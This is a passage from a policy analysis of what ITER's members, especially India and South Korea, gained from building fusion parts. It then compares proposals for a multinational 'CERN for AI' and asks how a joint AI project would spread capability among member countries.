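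Laban Coblentz, an American adviser to ITER's leadership, disagrees with the critics. He wants the United States to win the race, but he told Asia Times that people should emulate China instead of "bashing" it. He points out that China builds ordinary nuclear plants on schedule and brought roughly 140 French companies into the supply chain for one of its reactor designs. On this view, China's main advantage is its ability to finish large projects, which it did not get from ITER.

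The critics are probably right that ITER strengthened a competitor. However, every member accepted the terms, and China's rivals gained the same rights. They also benefited from the essential parts and assembly work that Chinese institutes supplied. Excluding China now would deny it the results of experiments that have not yet begun, but China would keep the skills it has gained from building magnets. ITER would also have to find another supplier for wall panels that SWIP took years to learn how to make.

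## What did India and South Korea gain from ITER?

India pays the same share of ITER's cost as China and also had a fusion programme before it joined. Its firms now build and repair reactor parts that are difficult to make, but its own tokamaks hold a plasma for less than a second, and it has no funded plan for a fusion power plant. South Korea had a stronger fusion programme than India and makes parts closer to the reactor's core.

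### A steel chamber 29 metres wide

India's largest package is the cryostat, the steel chamber that encloses the whole reactor and keeps heat away from the magnets. It is about 29 metres wide and 29 metres high and weighs some 3,800 tonnes. India's domestic agency, ITER-India, gave the contract to the engineering company Larsen & Toubro (L&T) in August 2012 (ITER, 2012). The finished chamber would have been too big to transport, so L&T made it in 54 segments at its factory in Hazira, on India's west coast, and completed the last one in June 2020.

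L&T already knew heavy steelwork well. In ITER's *Cryostat manufacturing comes to an end in India*, Bernard Bigot, then director-general, cites the nuclear plants, tankers and submarines the company had built. L&T also makes equipment for refineries and fertiliser plants, and one of its companies made the forgings for the cryostat.

The new problem was making something this large so precisely. Stainless steel conducts heat poorly and expands a lot when hot, so thick plates bend out of shape as welders join them. According to *Manufacturing and Assembly of ITER Cryostat* (Patel, Joshi and colleagues, 2021), ITER's limits on the cryostat's shape were three times as strict as those in the American engineering code for pressure vessels. For example, the ring that carries the weight of the magnets and vacuum vessel had to be flat to within 12 millimetres.

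L&T first practised on full-size slices of the chamber. Its engineers bent the plates slightly the wrong way before welding, then turned them over in a planned order so the distortions cancelled out. The practice slice of the ring was flat to within 3 millimetres, and the real segments met the 12-millimetre limit. Elsewhere, a few segments missed the factory's own shape target but stayed within ITER's final limits.

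The vacuum made the welding harder too. Pumps will lower the pressure in the cryostat to about a billionth of atmospheric pressure, so welds on its boundary must go all the way through the metal. The code did not cover some of these joints, and L&T had to design them and prove them on test pieces.

L&T did not learn every part of making the cryostat. The ITER Organization designed it with help from ITER-India, although L&T's website describes the company as involved from the design concept onwards. L&T's subcontractor, the German company MAN Energy Solutions, did the welding in France. It joined the segments into four large sections, finishing in March 2022, and also welded the first two sections together inside the reactor building. That joint, 90 metres around, took six months, including tests, according to ITER's *Cryostat base and lower cylinder are now one* (2021).

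### Did L&T win more work?

Praveen Bhatt, who runs L&T's nuclear business, said the company had learned to predict and control distortion and to machine very large parts. ITER quoted him in *An exceptional, yearslong industrial adventure* (2022), an article celebrating the end of the work, in which a supplier was unlikely to complain. But his account is believable because the paper by Patel and colleagues describes the same skills in detail, including where the results fell short.

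In October 2024 the ITER Organization hired L&T directly to position and weld the vacuum vessel's ports, as L&T (2024) announced. L&T classed the order as worth 10 to 25 billion rupees, or roughly $120–290 million. The job includes welding inside the reactor building, which L&T had left to MAN on the cryostat. L&T may use a subcontractor again, but this time it is also responsible for developing the tools and qualifying the process.

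In April 2025 L&T won a contract to design and make the long-armed robots that will install the panels lining ITER's vessel, according to *Machine Assembly IVC* (2025). It is also making extensions for the ports through which operators will view the inside of the vessel. L&T Heavy Engineering offers itself as a partner for a European contract to make port structures (*Partnership opportunities*, 2026).

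These orders show that ITER trusts L&T with harder work than before, but they all come from ITER, so they are not evidence of demand from anyone else. L&T's sales to refineries and nuclear plants do not show that its ITER work brought in new customers either, since it had those customers before 2012.

### Pipes, cooling towers and a probe beam

India's other packages range from ordinary industrial equipment to a machine that nobody has built before. The table lists the main ones, with information drawn from ITER, the suppliers and Nuclear Engineering International.

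| Package | Main firms | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Cryostat | L&T | all four sections finished in 2022 |
| Pipes for cold and warm gases | INOXCVA | about 4 km of cold and 6 km of warm lines installed by 2025 |
| Cooling water | L&T | equipment delivered by 2021 |
| Shielding inside the vessel's double wall | Avasarala, L&T | largely complete by 2020 |
| Diagnostic neutral beam | ITER-India and several suppliers | beam source still in assembly in September 2025 |

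Indian industry probably learned least from the cooling water system. It is large, with cooling towers that can remove 510 megawatts of heat, but it consists mostly of pumps, chillers and heat exchangers like those in any big plant. The shielding had more continuity with earlier work, because Avasarala had made jacks for the LHC before it made shielding blocks for ITER, and both jobs required precise metal parts.

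INOXCVA, the trading name of INOX India, is the best evidence that an Indian firm learned something it could sell elsewhere. The company already made tanks for very cold liquids. According to INOX India, it began at ITER in 2010 by designing a prototype pipe, and won the two main contracts in 2014 and 2015. The cold lines carry helium at about 4 degrees above absolute zero, so even a small heat leak matters. For a later set of flexible lines, the company patented internal supports that limit this leak, according to INOXCVA's *~4 km of Cryolines Installed, 10+ Years of Partnership*. Few European suppliers to ITER have reported new patents.

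ITER then hired INOXCVA for several other jobs, including pressure vessels that meet French nuclear rules, equipment for testing magnets and repairs to the thermal shields. In 2026 the company also won an order from CERN for cryogenic modules, according to Indian Chemical News' *INOX India kicks off FY27 with Rs 322 crore order wins*. Because CERN is an independent and demanding customer, its order is better evidence of the company's ability than the company's own claims. But the order is a small part of the business. Scientific equipment accounted for about 12% of the orders announced with it, and the largest order was for storage tanks for a private space company.

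At an event at ITER in October 2025, L&T, INOXCVA and Tata Consulting Engineers said that ITER had made them more competitive, both in fusion and in other fields. The ITER Organization gives no sales figures to support this. The CERN order partly supports INOXCVA's claim, but the only evidence that the other two firms gained outside fusion is their own statements.

### The beam that taught physicists

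India's scientists have learned most from the diagnostic neutral beam, which will measure how much helium, the waste product of fusion, builds up in ITER's plasma. The beam system produces charged hydrogen, accelerates it through 100,000 volts and removes the charge so that the beam can cross the magnetic field. The beam must then travel about 21 metres, and ITER's *Testing a neutral beam for diagnostics* gives the limit on its spread as 7 milliradians, or about 15 centimetres over that distance.

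ITER-India built a test hall for the diagnostic beam, though it was not obliged to, and two smaller machines for practice. By September 2025, one of the smaller machines had produced a neutral beam of about 1 ampere at 30,000 volts (Singh 2025, *Diagnostic beam for ITER (INTF)*). ITER needs 20 amperes at 100,000 volts. Singh's team also changed the design of the final source during manufacture because of what researchers had learned at a similar facility in Padua.

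This work is more like research than supplying parts, and the people doing it work at the institute that runs India's tokamaks. They can use what they learn to heat plasmas in an Indian machine, and they will keep the practice machines when the main components go to France. But the work is very late. ITER first expected the full tests to begin in January 2015, then between 2021 and 2024. In 2025, the team was still assembling the beam source.

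### India's own tokamaks

The Institute for Plasma Research (IPR) in Gandhinagar upgraded its first tokamak, Aditya, in 2016. Its larger machine, SST-1, has superconducting magnets and should in principle hold a plasma for a long time. IPR first assembled it in 2004, but tests up to 2007 revealed leaks. Sen said in a talk that the repairs required new electrical joints and cold shields, and at the time he expected a first plasma in December 2012.

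After India joined ITER in December 2005, the Government of India told parliament that its SST-1 tokamak would be among the first machines to hold a plasma for a thousand seconds. By mid-2025, India's tokamaks had held plasmas for a few hundred milliseconds. China's EAST, which is two years younger than SST-1, has held one for more than a thousand seconds.

Dinesh Aswal, IPR's director, argues in Shaastra's *India needs a national fusion energy mission* (2025) that the Indian machines were meant to lay foundations rather than break records. This is reasonable for Aditya, a small machine with copper magnets. It is less convincing for SST-1, because "SST" stands for "steady state superconducting tokamak" and the government had promised a near-record.

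IPR is still improving its equipment. According to *India’s nuclear journey* (Basu, 2026), it commissioned a small spherical tokamak in 2026, and in September it added a 400-kilowatt microwave source to heat the plasma in SST-1. Private firms have also become interested. *India’s first private nuclear fusion push* (Business Today, 2026) describes a compact tokamak called Pragya from the start-up Pranos Fusion.

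In 2025 Aswal and two colleagues proposed a roadmap with three steps:

- **SST-Bharat**, a tokamak producing about 170 megawatts of fusion power, which would take about ten years to build
- **a fusion–fission hybrid**, in which neutrons from fusion split uranium or thorium in a surrounding blanket, to generate electricity sooner
- **a demonstration power plant** of 250 megawatts by about 2060

Aswal puts the cost of SST-Bharat at 200 to 250 billion rupees (roughly $2.3–2.9 billion). The government has not committed that money. Business Standard's *India brings nuclear fusion into energy planning as deployment talks begin* (2026) reports that the power ministry appointed a committee in January 2026 to write its own roadmap for fusion power, and that draft regulations now cover fusion reactors. Prabhat Ranjan, who chairs the committee, co-founded a fusion start-up, so he has a stake in what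 it recommends. Rohit Vijay of CSEP, an Indian policy institute, told the newspaper that none of this amounts to a funded programme to build a fusion power plant.

### Did ITER take money from research at home?

ITER has taken most of India's fusion budget in at least some years. In the 2007–2012 five-year plan, the government allotted IPR 12.6 billion rupees, of which 8.7 billion (69%) was for ITER. That left less than 0.8 billion rupees a year for the institute's other work.

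India's share of ITER has also become more expensive. The government originally approved 25 billion rupees over ten years, while Nuclear Engineering International now puts the share at 100 billion. The two figures may not cover the same costs, and inflation explains some of the difference.

More recent budgets do not show ITER spending separately from domestic work. The Department of Atomic Energy's *Research and Development Projects* (2025) lists 49.5 billion rupees for IPR's projects over five years, more than for any other institute in the department, including BARC, India's main nuclear laboratory. ITER is the most likely reason that a fusion institute ranks first, since IPR has not been building a large machine of its own. The national budget for 2025–26 includes the ITER contribution in a general line for research projects and has no separate line for a fusion reactor.

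If India had stayed out of ITER, IPR might not have received the 8.7 billion rupees. The money might have gone to fission or to something unrelated to energy, because a finance ministry has to pay for parts owed under a treaty but can refuse, year after year, to fund a new tokamak. India's priorities in 2026 support this view. Spending on nuclear research and development rises by 88% in the 2026–27 budget, according to PSU Watch's *Budget 2026-27*, but three-quarters of the total goes to BARC.

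The money India would save by leaving ITER would not cover the cost of SST-Bharat. India is to contribute 7.45 billion rupees to ITER, according to Times of Oman's *India contributes ₹745 crore to multi-country International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor* (2026). If that is the payment for one year, SST-Bharat would need about three times as much every year for a decade.

ITER may have competed with SST-1 more directly for people. ITER-India is part of IPR, so engineers who managed ITER contracts were unavailable to repair SST-1. But SST-1's leaks appeared by 2007, before most of the ITER work began, so ITER could at most have slowed the repairs.

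India may also have been slow to use its places in France. In 2022 two members of parliament asked the government whether India had posted only 25 people to ITER instead of 100 and had lost experience as a result. The Department of Atomic Energy's *Status of ITER Project* (2022) records one of these questions, which included an allegation that India had owed ITER cash since 2017. A question in parliament is weak evidence, and the figure of 25 may leave out people on loan from Indian institutes. By 2025 about 200 Indians were working at the site.

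Aswal considers the two programmes complementary and calls ITER "our global classroom" and SST-Bharat "our local workshop". The comparison is fair but incomplete, because India has been paying for ITER since 2005 and has not yet approved SST-Bharat.

### South Korea's head start

South Korea began its KSTAR superconducting tokamak project in 1995 and first ran the machine in 2008. Its strongest magnets use niobium-tin, as ITER's do, so Korean engineers had handled that brittle material before they worked on ITER's cable. In early 2024 KSTAR's operators reported holding a plasma at 100 million °C for 48 seconds, roughly a hundred times as long as India's machines have run.

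South Korea's ITER work also builds on KSTAR more directly than India's builds on Aditya. The shipbuilder Hyundai Heavy Industries made KSTAR's vacuum vessel and then South Korea's sectors of the ITER vessel. South Korea's share of the ITER vessel later grew from two sectors to four, which suggests that the other members trusted its work.

The thermal shields that South Korea supplied needed repairs, and ITER gave some of the repair work to INOXCVA. Korean industry also made vessel sectors, but ITER awarded the contract for joining them to an American company, according to ITER's *Westinghouse wins major contract for vacuum vessel welding*.

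South Korea has a clearer use for the experience than India does. In July 2024 its government adopted a strategy to speed up fusion development and planned to spend 1.2 trillion won (about $870 million) on technology, private industry and training. This is much less than China is spending and does not pay for a power plant, but Korean firms and engineers can expect some further fusion work at home. Aswal names South Korea, China and France as countries that advanced because government and industry supported fusion consistently. He was arguing for a larger Indian budget, but KSTAR's results fit his claim.

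### Why the results differ

The type of package explains part of the difference. India's cryostat is a huge steel vessel, close to what L&T already made, so the company could improve quickly and can use the same methods on other large vessels. But L&T learned nothing from it about making magnets or plasma-facing parts. India had no share in ITER's magnets, the work that might have helped most with SST-1's joint and cooling problems. Chinese institutes made magnet parts for ITER and needed the same skills for their next machines.

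Earlier experience also matters, but India's case shows that it has to be relevant. The Institute for Plasma Research had physicists who understood tokamaks, and Larsen & Toubro had excellent welders, but India had never successfully run a superconducting tokamak when it joined ITER. China had already run one for a decade. South Korea was still building its own, KSTAR, when it joined, but had it working within a few years.

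Domestic demand probably explains most of what happened afterwards. Chinese firms such as Shanghai Electric could sell to fusion projects in China as well as to ITER, while L&T has had no comparable order in India. The Indian government aims to reach 100 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2047, up from about 9 today, largely through fission. L&T's welders should therefore have plenty of nuclear work, but little of it will be on fusion cryostats.

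Aswal wants Indian firms to help design SST-Bharat from the start instead of only supplying parts, but timing could make this difficult. Even if the government approved the machine in 2027, L&T might not start on its cryostat until around 2030, ten years after it finished the last segment for ITER. Many of the people who learned to keep the ITER cryostat's plates flat will have retired or changed jobs by then, unless orders from ITER and fusion projects abroad keep the team together.

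## What would members of a joint AI project receive?

A country that builds parts for ITER knows roughly which skills it is paying for, because its procurement arrangements specify the parts. A joint AI project would mainly produce a trained model, stored as weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run and adapt the model. But to train the next model, a country needs people who have prepared training data and dealt with training runs that went wrong, and it cannot get that experience from the weights.

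Proposals for a "CERN for AI" differ on whether members would receive model weights, the skill to make new models, or neither. In one version that Chatham House discusses, the laboratory would test other developers' models for safety rather than build its own, and would give away its testing methods, auditing tools and data. Researchers from countries with little computing power could take part, but they would learn to examine models rather than train them. This version would also risk spreading models, because researchers may have to copy a company's model to test it, and the copy could leak.

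Most of the other plans involve building models.

### A European laboratory with two levels of secrecy

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out a detailed plan for a European public laboratory that would build general-purpose AI reliable enough for hospitals and manufacturers. The laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Its average yearly cost would be roughly eight times what CERN's members contribute each year. The founding members would be Britain, Switzerland, Canada and countries in the European Economic Area, which includes the EU.

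The plan borrows from ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA, and from similar newer agencies such as Britain's ARIA. These agencies pick an unusually able person to direct each programme. In the European plan, a director would spend three months defending a proposal before experts, and would then have wide freedom for five to seven years to fund anyone who could help. Much of this work would take place in universities and companies across the member countries, so staff there would gain the experience.

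A second group of programmes, including the most sensitive research and the scaling-up of large models, would use in-house teams, often at a secure central site. Countries far from the site would therefore have fewer chances to learn the work that matters most for building their own model.

Membership would also have tiers. Full members would have access to the most sensitive models and a vote weighted partly by how much they invest. Partial members would pay less and get only cloud-based products and non-sensitive basic research. Petropoulos and colleagues compare these tiers to CERN's full members, associates and observers. But CERN publishes its results for everyone, so its tiers mostly affect votes and contracts.

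What outsiders and firms receive would change as the models improve:

- **At first**, the laboratory would release its models openly.
- **When open release became too dangerous**, it would license the weights to vetted firms in return for funding.
- **When a model raised extreme security concerns**, it would keep the weights and only let customers send requests to the model.

A member's companies could therefore end up holding the weights of older models while paying to use the best one. They already pay American companies to use their models, but in a joint project their government would have a vote on the terms.

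The plan does not guarantee any country a share of the jobs. Petropoulos and colleagues argue that the laboratory must not have nationality requirements in hiring, and they want to limit governments' influence over which programmes get money, because governments might favour their own industries. The laboratory would then have nothing like CERN's industrial return coefficient. It would probably do better research, but a small member could pay for years and have hardly any of its nationals on the in-house teams.

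One purpose of this plan is to spread capability among members, but not beyond them. Petropoulos and colleagues want scientists to take techniques back to their home institutions, and give this as a reason to involve partner countries early. They also want the project to have the power to expel a member for unauthorised transfer of technology. If an engineer goes home and starts a similar project, it could be hard to tell whether this is the intended sharing or an unauthorised transfer.

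### Could middle-sized countries build a leading model?

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, November 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a partnership of "bridge powers" that excludes the United States and China. Bridge powers are countries that have good researchers, data and some computing power but cannot keep up with the leading models alone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) starts from the same view, that no middle power can match the United States or China on its own.

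Abecassis and colleagues argue that without a joint project, these countries must either rely on American or Chinese models or risk their economies and armed forces falling behind. If they rely on those models, the supplier can cut them off or raise prices.

The argument for pooling rests on how the costs of AI behave. The cost of running a model grows with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use. Training costs the same however many people use the result, so partners can split it. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the most expensive training run of 2025 cost about $0.48 billion and that this figure grows 2.4-fold each year:

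cost in 2028 = $0.48 billion × 2.4³ ≈ $6.6 billion

Ten equal partners would pay about $0.7 billion each for that run. The estimate leaves out researchers' pay, and a leading company may do several such projects a year. The estimate may also be too low, because the same formula gives about $1.15 billion for 2026, while Abecassis and colleagues note that the head of Anthropic expected runs costing $5–10 billion by then. Governments would have to commit to the project without knowing its cost to within a factor of five.

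Computing power is the weakest part of the case. In October 2025 the United States had AI chips equivalent to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100s, China had 231,000, and the G7 countries other than the United States had 79,000. The EU plans five "Gigafactories", large data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each, by 2027. If those chips were equivalent to H100s, they would total about half of what the United States had in 2025. Newer chips would provide more computing power, but American companies design them, so the partnership would still depend on the country it is meant to be independent of. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge this dependence.

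They are more optimistic about recruiting researchers. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers, 87 come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That is an upper limit on how many of them the partnership might attract, because it includes people who left long ago, such as a British researcher who has spent 20 years in California. Only about a third of the researchers who left Germany for the United States came back. High salaries and a public mission might bring back a larger share, but nobody has tried this on such a scale.

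The partnership would also share the cost of expert data labelling, and would pursue new methods instead of matching the leaders' spending. Abecassis and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which built models fairly close to the leading ones with less money.

These countries could instead use models that other developers release openly. Abecassis and colleagues accept that this may be enough for many commercial uses, but they object that licences can forbid military use and that security agencies may block releases once open models become dangerous enough. They also expect the gap to widen if AI speeds up AI research. The case for the partnership therefore depends heavily on whether companies keep releasing strong models. If they do, many governments could get most of what they need for much less money.

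Members would get guaranteed, low-cost access to the partnership's models, probably under licence. Their rights might be equal, or might depend on what they contributed, including computing power, data and staff. Abecassis and colleagues also want members to share the industrial secrets they develop together, because leading AI companies protect their methods mainly by secrecy rather than patents. Members might therefore learn very little if the partnership shared only patents. ITER's treaty sets much more cautious terms for trade secrets that firms already had.

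The main purpose of this plan is to spread capability. Abecassis and colleagues say having many members would help, since countries with different interests would find it harder to agree to withhold a model. But they want only a few core sites, so that skilled people work close together. Members without a site would get the model but less of the experience. The plan also aims to strengthen members' armed forces, whereas CERN's convention forbids work for military requirements.

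### One project for the whole world

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, describes a project that would be built from existing companies and include both the United States and, eventually, China. One company might commit 1% of its computing power, a second would match it, and the first would then raise its share to 3%, so no company would have to take a large risk at once. Countries could also promise to join if enough others did.

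The project would work in four steps, which would overlap in practice:

1. design highly secure chips and data centres
2. do safety research together and agree on how to proceed
3. combine computing power and methods to build AI far beyond human ability
4. distribute the benefits, including smaller versions of the model, around the world

Security and safety come first because pooling the best methods early would make them easier to steal. Brundage also hopes that a single project with a large lead could slow down when it needed more time for safety, which is hard for companies in close competition.

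He wants the United States to lead from the start, with early help from its closest intelligence partners and from countries that matter to chip production, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. He argues that the project would soon have to address the question of China, given China's strength in AI and Taiwan's role in making chips. He admits that the American and Chinese governments have little or no trust in each other, but argues that they share an interest in avoiding a catastrophe and that a first step carried out openly might persuade China to join. This gives China a reason to consider joining, but leaves open what either government would accept.

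Brundage suggests dividing the project's secrets among its staff, but testing this approach before relying on it. One team might know a new training method while another knows how to run the model cheaply, so a person who left could take only part of the knowledge to a rival. He recognises that this might make it harder for outsiders to trust the project.

A member country would receive finished AI systems, through remote use of the strongest model, perhaps with limits, and the weights of weaker ones. Its people would gain a narrow skill. This is almost the opposite of what a country gets from making a component for ITER. Brundage wants the project to spread AI's benefits, but he treats the spread of the ability to build AI as a risk to contain. He would give many countries a say in decisions while keeping the capability in one project. He leaves open who would own and sell the results.

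### A university institute for visitors

The Stanford plan puts more weight on training people. *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, May 2022) proposed an institute at an American university, funded jointly by the United States and "like-minded" countries. Each country would pay according to its means and could contribute staff, hardware or data as well as money. The institute would have a permanent laboratory and would host researchers for short stays, fellowships and exchanges.

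Most of the research would be unclassified, so visitors would need some background checks but not American security clearances. A founding agreement would settle who owns inventions and how members share data. The institute's aims, according to Zhang and colleagues, include building members' capacities and reinforcing American leadership in AI.

Of these plans, this one is closest to the way CERN trains its visiting users, but it is far too small to teach anyone to build a leading model. The American research institutes that Zhang and colleagues cite as examples each receive up to $4 million a year, less than a hundredth of the cost of the largest training run in 2025. Zhang and colleagues also recommend choosing the first members more for shared values than for technical ability. That would make it easier for technically weaker countries to join, but they may lack the absorptive capacity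 to use what their visitors learn.

The table compares the four plans.

| | European laboratory | Bridge powers | Brundage's project | Stanford institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | European countries and Canada | middle-sized AI powers | US first, China later, eventually all | US and like-minded countries |
| Place of work | members' institutes and a secure site | a few core sites | secure data centres, perhaps in several places | an American university |
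| Access to the best model | full members, perhaps only as a service | guaranteed, probably by licence | remote, perhaps with limits | no leading model planned |
| Computing power | shared centres | pooled from members | pooled from companies | commercial cloud, later its own |
| Ownership of results | the laboratory, with some rights for funders | all members, or according to contribution | undecided | set by the founding agreement |
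| Staff | any nationality | returning experts and members' staff | mostly from existing companies | permanent staff and visitors |
| Spread of capability | purpose among members, risk outside | purpose | risk | purpose |

### What Europe has started

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources "similar to the approach taken with CERN" (quoted in *CERN for AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations). The Commission later announced RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. The think tank's *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* urges the Commission to give RAISE much of the public computing time in the Gigafactories and a central hub where researchers train large models.

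Hoos and Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of the board of a European network of AI laboratories, describe the Commission's AI for Science effort as largely a set of research grants. Grants build capacity in the universities that win them, and the researchers do not have to move. But a grant-funded team would probably not learn to train a model that needs tens of thousands of chips.

On 2 December 2026 seven European countries launched something closer to a joint laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), a French presidential statement, describes it as a public-private effort to advance "sovereign" AI research. It will be non-profit, with public computing time and €800 million in private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier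 research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion, with work expected to begin in the second quarter of 2027.

*Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), from Le Fil IA's automated news service, reports that the partners would pool 100 million hours of chip time a year. That equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, less than half the number in the German supercomputer Jupiter. Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimates that a laboratory would need some 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips to compete with the leading companies by 2026. EFAI can hardly win by training larger models, so its plan to study new designs, such as models of the physical world, is a sensible use of a small budget.

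Because EFAI is meant to be an open laboratory, countries outside it may be able to use much of what it publishes. The seven founders' advantage would then come mainly from their researchers' experience, as it does for CERN's members. The founders clearly want to spread capability to Europe, and they seem to accept its spread beyond Europe as a side effect.

Another European scheme would pass its results to companies. *Frontier AI Initiative*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, supports an EU plan to develop new AI firms until "private capital can take over". A few firms would then have much of the skill, and the countries where they settled would gain most.

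Project Tapestry goes furthest in keeping the work in participants' own countries. The AI Alliance, a non-profit group that IBM and Meta founded, wants to use the project to test whether institutions around the world can develop a leading model together without one central laboratory. AI Productivity's *AI Alliance Launches Project Tapestry to Build Frontier AI Through Global Coalition* lists participants from Switzerland, India, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. If the project works, each institution will have done part of the training itself, so the method itself would spread capability. So far the project has held a meeting of about 30 people and published a planning report.

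### Is it still CERN?

Critics object that these AI plans invoke CERN's reputation without the open basic science that earned it. Under several of the plans, the projects would keep their best results secret and license or sell others. Swissinfo reports that the EU's planned centre would work on innovation and production as well as research, and would have several hubs instead of one headquarters.

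Hoos and Irgens accuse the Commission of "playing with words", but they want to keep the label and build something that deserves it. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from an association of technical universities, summarises their demand as a single "big science" centre. They name six features behind CERN's success:

- a treaty between governments
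- independence from industry and from any single government, with only public funding
- a scientific and a political delegate from each member
- large and stable budgets
- one main site
- researchers who come for a time and then go home

This list does not include open publication. Hoos also helped write the bridge-power blueprint, under which members would share industrial secrets among themselves. Even Hoos, who defends the name strictly, seems to value CERN's treaty and money more than its openness.

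The European plan from Petropoulos and colleagues also departs from the list. It would do without a treaty, because negotiating one would take years, and it would accept private money and have only political representatives on its board. Its supporters reply that they are copying how CERN brings talent and equipment together, and that AI needs a different structure. They want the laboratory to be open by default and to justify any secrecy. Brundage prefers "CERN" to the other popular label, a "Manhattan Project for AI", because CERN suggests civilian work for the whole world, but he is unsure whether he will keep using it.

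The supporters have a good reason for some secrecy. A thief could misuse a powerful AI model the day he stole it, whereas publishing the mass of the Higgs boson carries little risk. But secrecy weakens the last feature on Hoos and Irgens's list, which matters most for national capacity. An engineer returning from a secure AI laboratory might not be allowed to share the most useful part of what she learned, although a physicist returning from CERN can teach her students everything she learned there.

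## Would a joint AI project strengthen rival national programmes?

A joint AI project would probably strengthen its members' national programmes, and faster than CERN or ITER did. Anyone with access to a trained model's weights can copy them, and AI methods spread within months. But most countries lack the computing power to fully use what their people would learn. A rival programme (one that competes with the joint project or with another member) might also gain less than its competitors fear, because it can already download strong models, read published research and hire experienced people.

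### What members would bring home

Staff returning from a joint project would bring back tacit knowledge, such as which small experiments predict the results of a large one. *The network advantage* (2026), a study of AI patenting, describes model design and tuning as requiring expertise that written sources cannot fully convey. Abecassis and colleagues give the example of Meta, which had plenty of chips and data but, in their view, struggled to build a leading model partly because it had too few leading researchers.

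A foreign-funded laboratory can strengthen a rival when its staff take their skills elsewhere. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft Research Asia, which the American company set up in 1998 to draw on Chinese talent. Its first head, Kaifu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. American developers benefited too, because in 2015 a team at the laboratory published deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced the field. Lee might have started an AI company without working for Microsoft, so the case illustrates how people spread skills but doesn't measure the effect.

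Members would probably learn less from contracts than they do at ITER. The most valuable purchases would be chips, mostly from American companies, and much of the work on data centres would resemble the ordinary construction that French firms do for CERN. Security work is a likely exception. Brundage writes that today's large AI data centres are insecure, that the secure ones are small, and that the protected parts of current chips cannot hold a full-size model. A project that ordered a large, secure data centre would be asking its suppliers to develop something new, which is the kind of order that made CERN's suppliers more inventive. A member's firms would learn from this only if they won some of the work.

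A joint AI project would differ from ITER most in its results, which would be much easier to copy. A country that has the drawings for one of ITER's largest magnets still has to build a coil weighing more than 300 tonnes, but an AI model is a set of files. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a Chinese model that anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. At one byte each, they take up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Copying the model costs almost nothing, although running it requires many expensive chips.

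| What spreads | CERN and ITER | Joint AI project |
|---|---|---|
| People's skills | visiting users return to their institutes; members' own staff make parts | training methods and research judgement, if staff see enough of the work |
| Suppliers' skills | firms that develop something new become more capable after several years | mostly secure chips and data centres, in the countries that win the work |
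| Results | papers and designs, from which others still have to build | weights and code that work as soon as someone copies them to enough chips |

### Why AI capability could spread faster

An AI model can help build its successor by writing code, preparing training data and running experiments. A member that received the weights, or even good remote access, would therefore be able to use the model for part of the work of its own programme. ITER's reactor will produce data for later reactors, but it cannot do the work of building them.

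Keeping the weights secret would not fully prevent this, because a developer can train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Ho and colleagues warned in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) that participants could clone a model this way. In July 2026 the White House accused the Chinese company Moonshot of using distillation to copy Fable, a model from the American company Anthropic, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, Osmonbekov reported in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026). Analysts told her that China's progress was also due to its developers becoming more efficient.

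People who leave a project also take its secrets with them. Brundage notes that so many people move between AI companies and countries that it is hard to keep a competitive advantage. A returning researcher could put a new method to use quickly. *The network advantage* describes the path from paper to working application in AI as short and direct, whereas a returning fusion engineer might wait ten years for the next reactor.

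AI capability could also spread to more countries than the ability to make parts for ITER. A member needs firms that can forge, weld and wind coils to make those parts, but a small country with a few good engineers could run a copied AI model on rented chips.

### Why it could spread more slowly

Training a leading AI model takes a great deal of computing power, which very few countries have. According to Abecassis and colleagues, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing power in October 2025, China 15%, the European Union 5% and all other countries together about 5%. The shares may have changed since then, but a large gap almost certainly remains.

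Suppose some Europeans returned from a joint project with a method that made training three times as efficient. The EU's 5% share of computing power could then do as much training as China's 15% could without the method. But once American developers learned the method, they would again be able to do 15 times as much training as the EU. Knowledge from a joint project would help a country catch up only until its competitors had it too.

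Secrecy would limit what each person learned, especially if the project divided its methods among separate teams, as Brundage suggests. Ho and colleagues suggest restricting information and controlling how researchers use the models. An engineer might return knowing one stage of training very well and little about the others. In contrast, staff at India's RRCAT laboratory followed the LHC's corrector magnets from the first coil to the finished series.

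Most plans would also concentrate the work in a few places. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, proposes at most five campuses with fast connections between them. Institutes in a member country without a campus might never work on a large training run, whereas ITER's members must supply finished parts and so have to learn how to make them.

A joint AI project could also give each member part of the work. Abecassis and colleagues cite French and British centres that are developing ways to train a model across several sites while each site keeps control of its data. If a member ran part of a training job at home, its engineers would learn how to keep thousands of chips working together. Splitting the job across sites would reduce performance somewhat, because concentrated computing power still works better.

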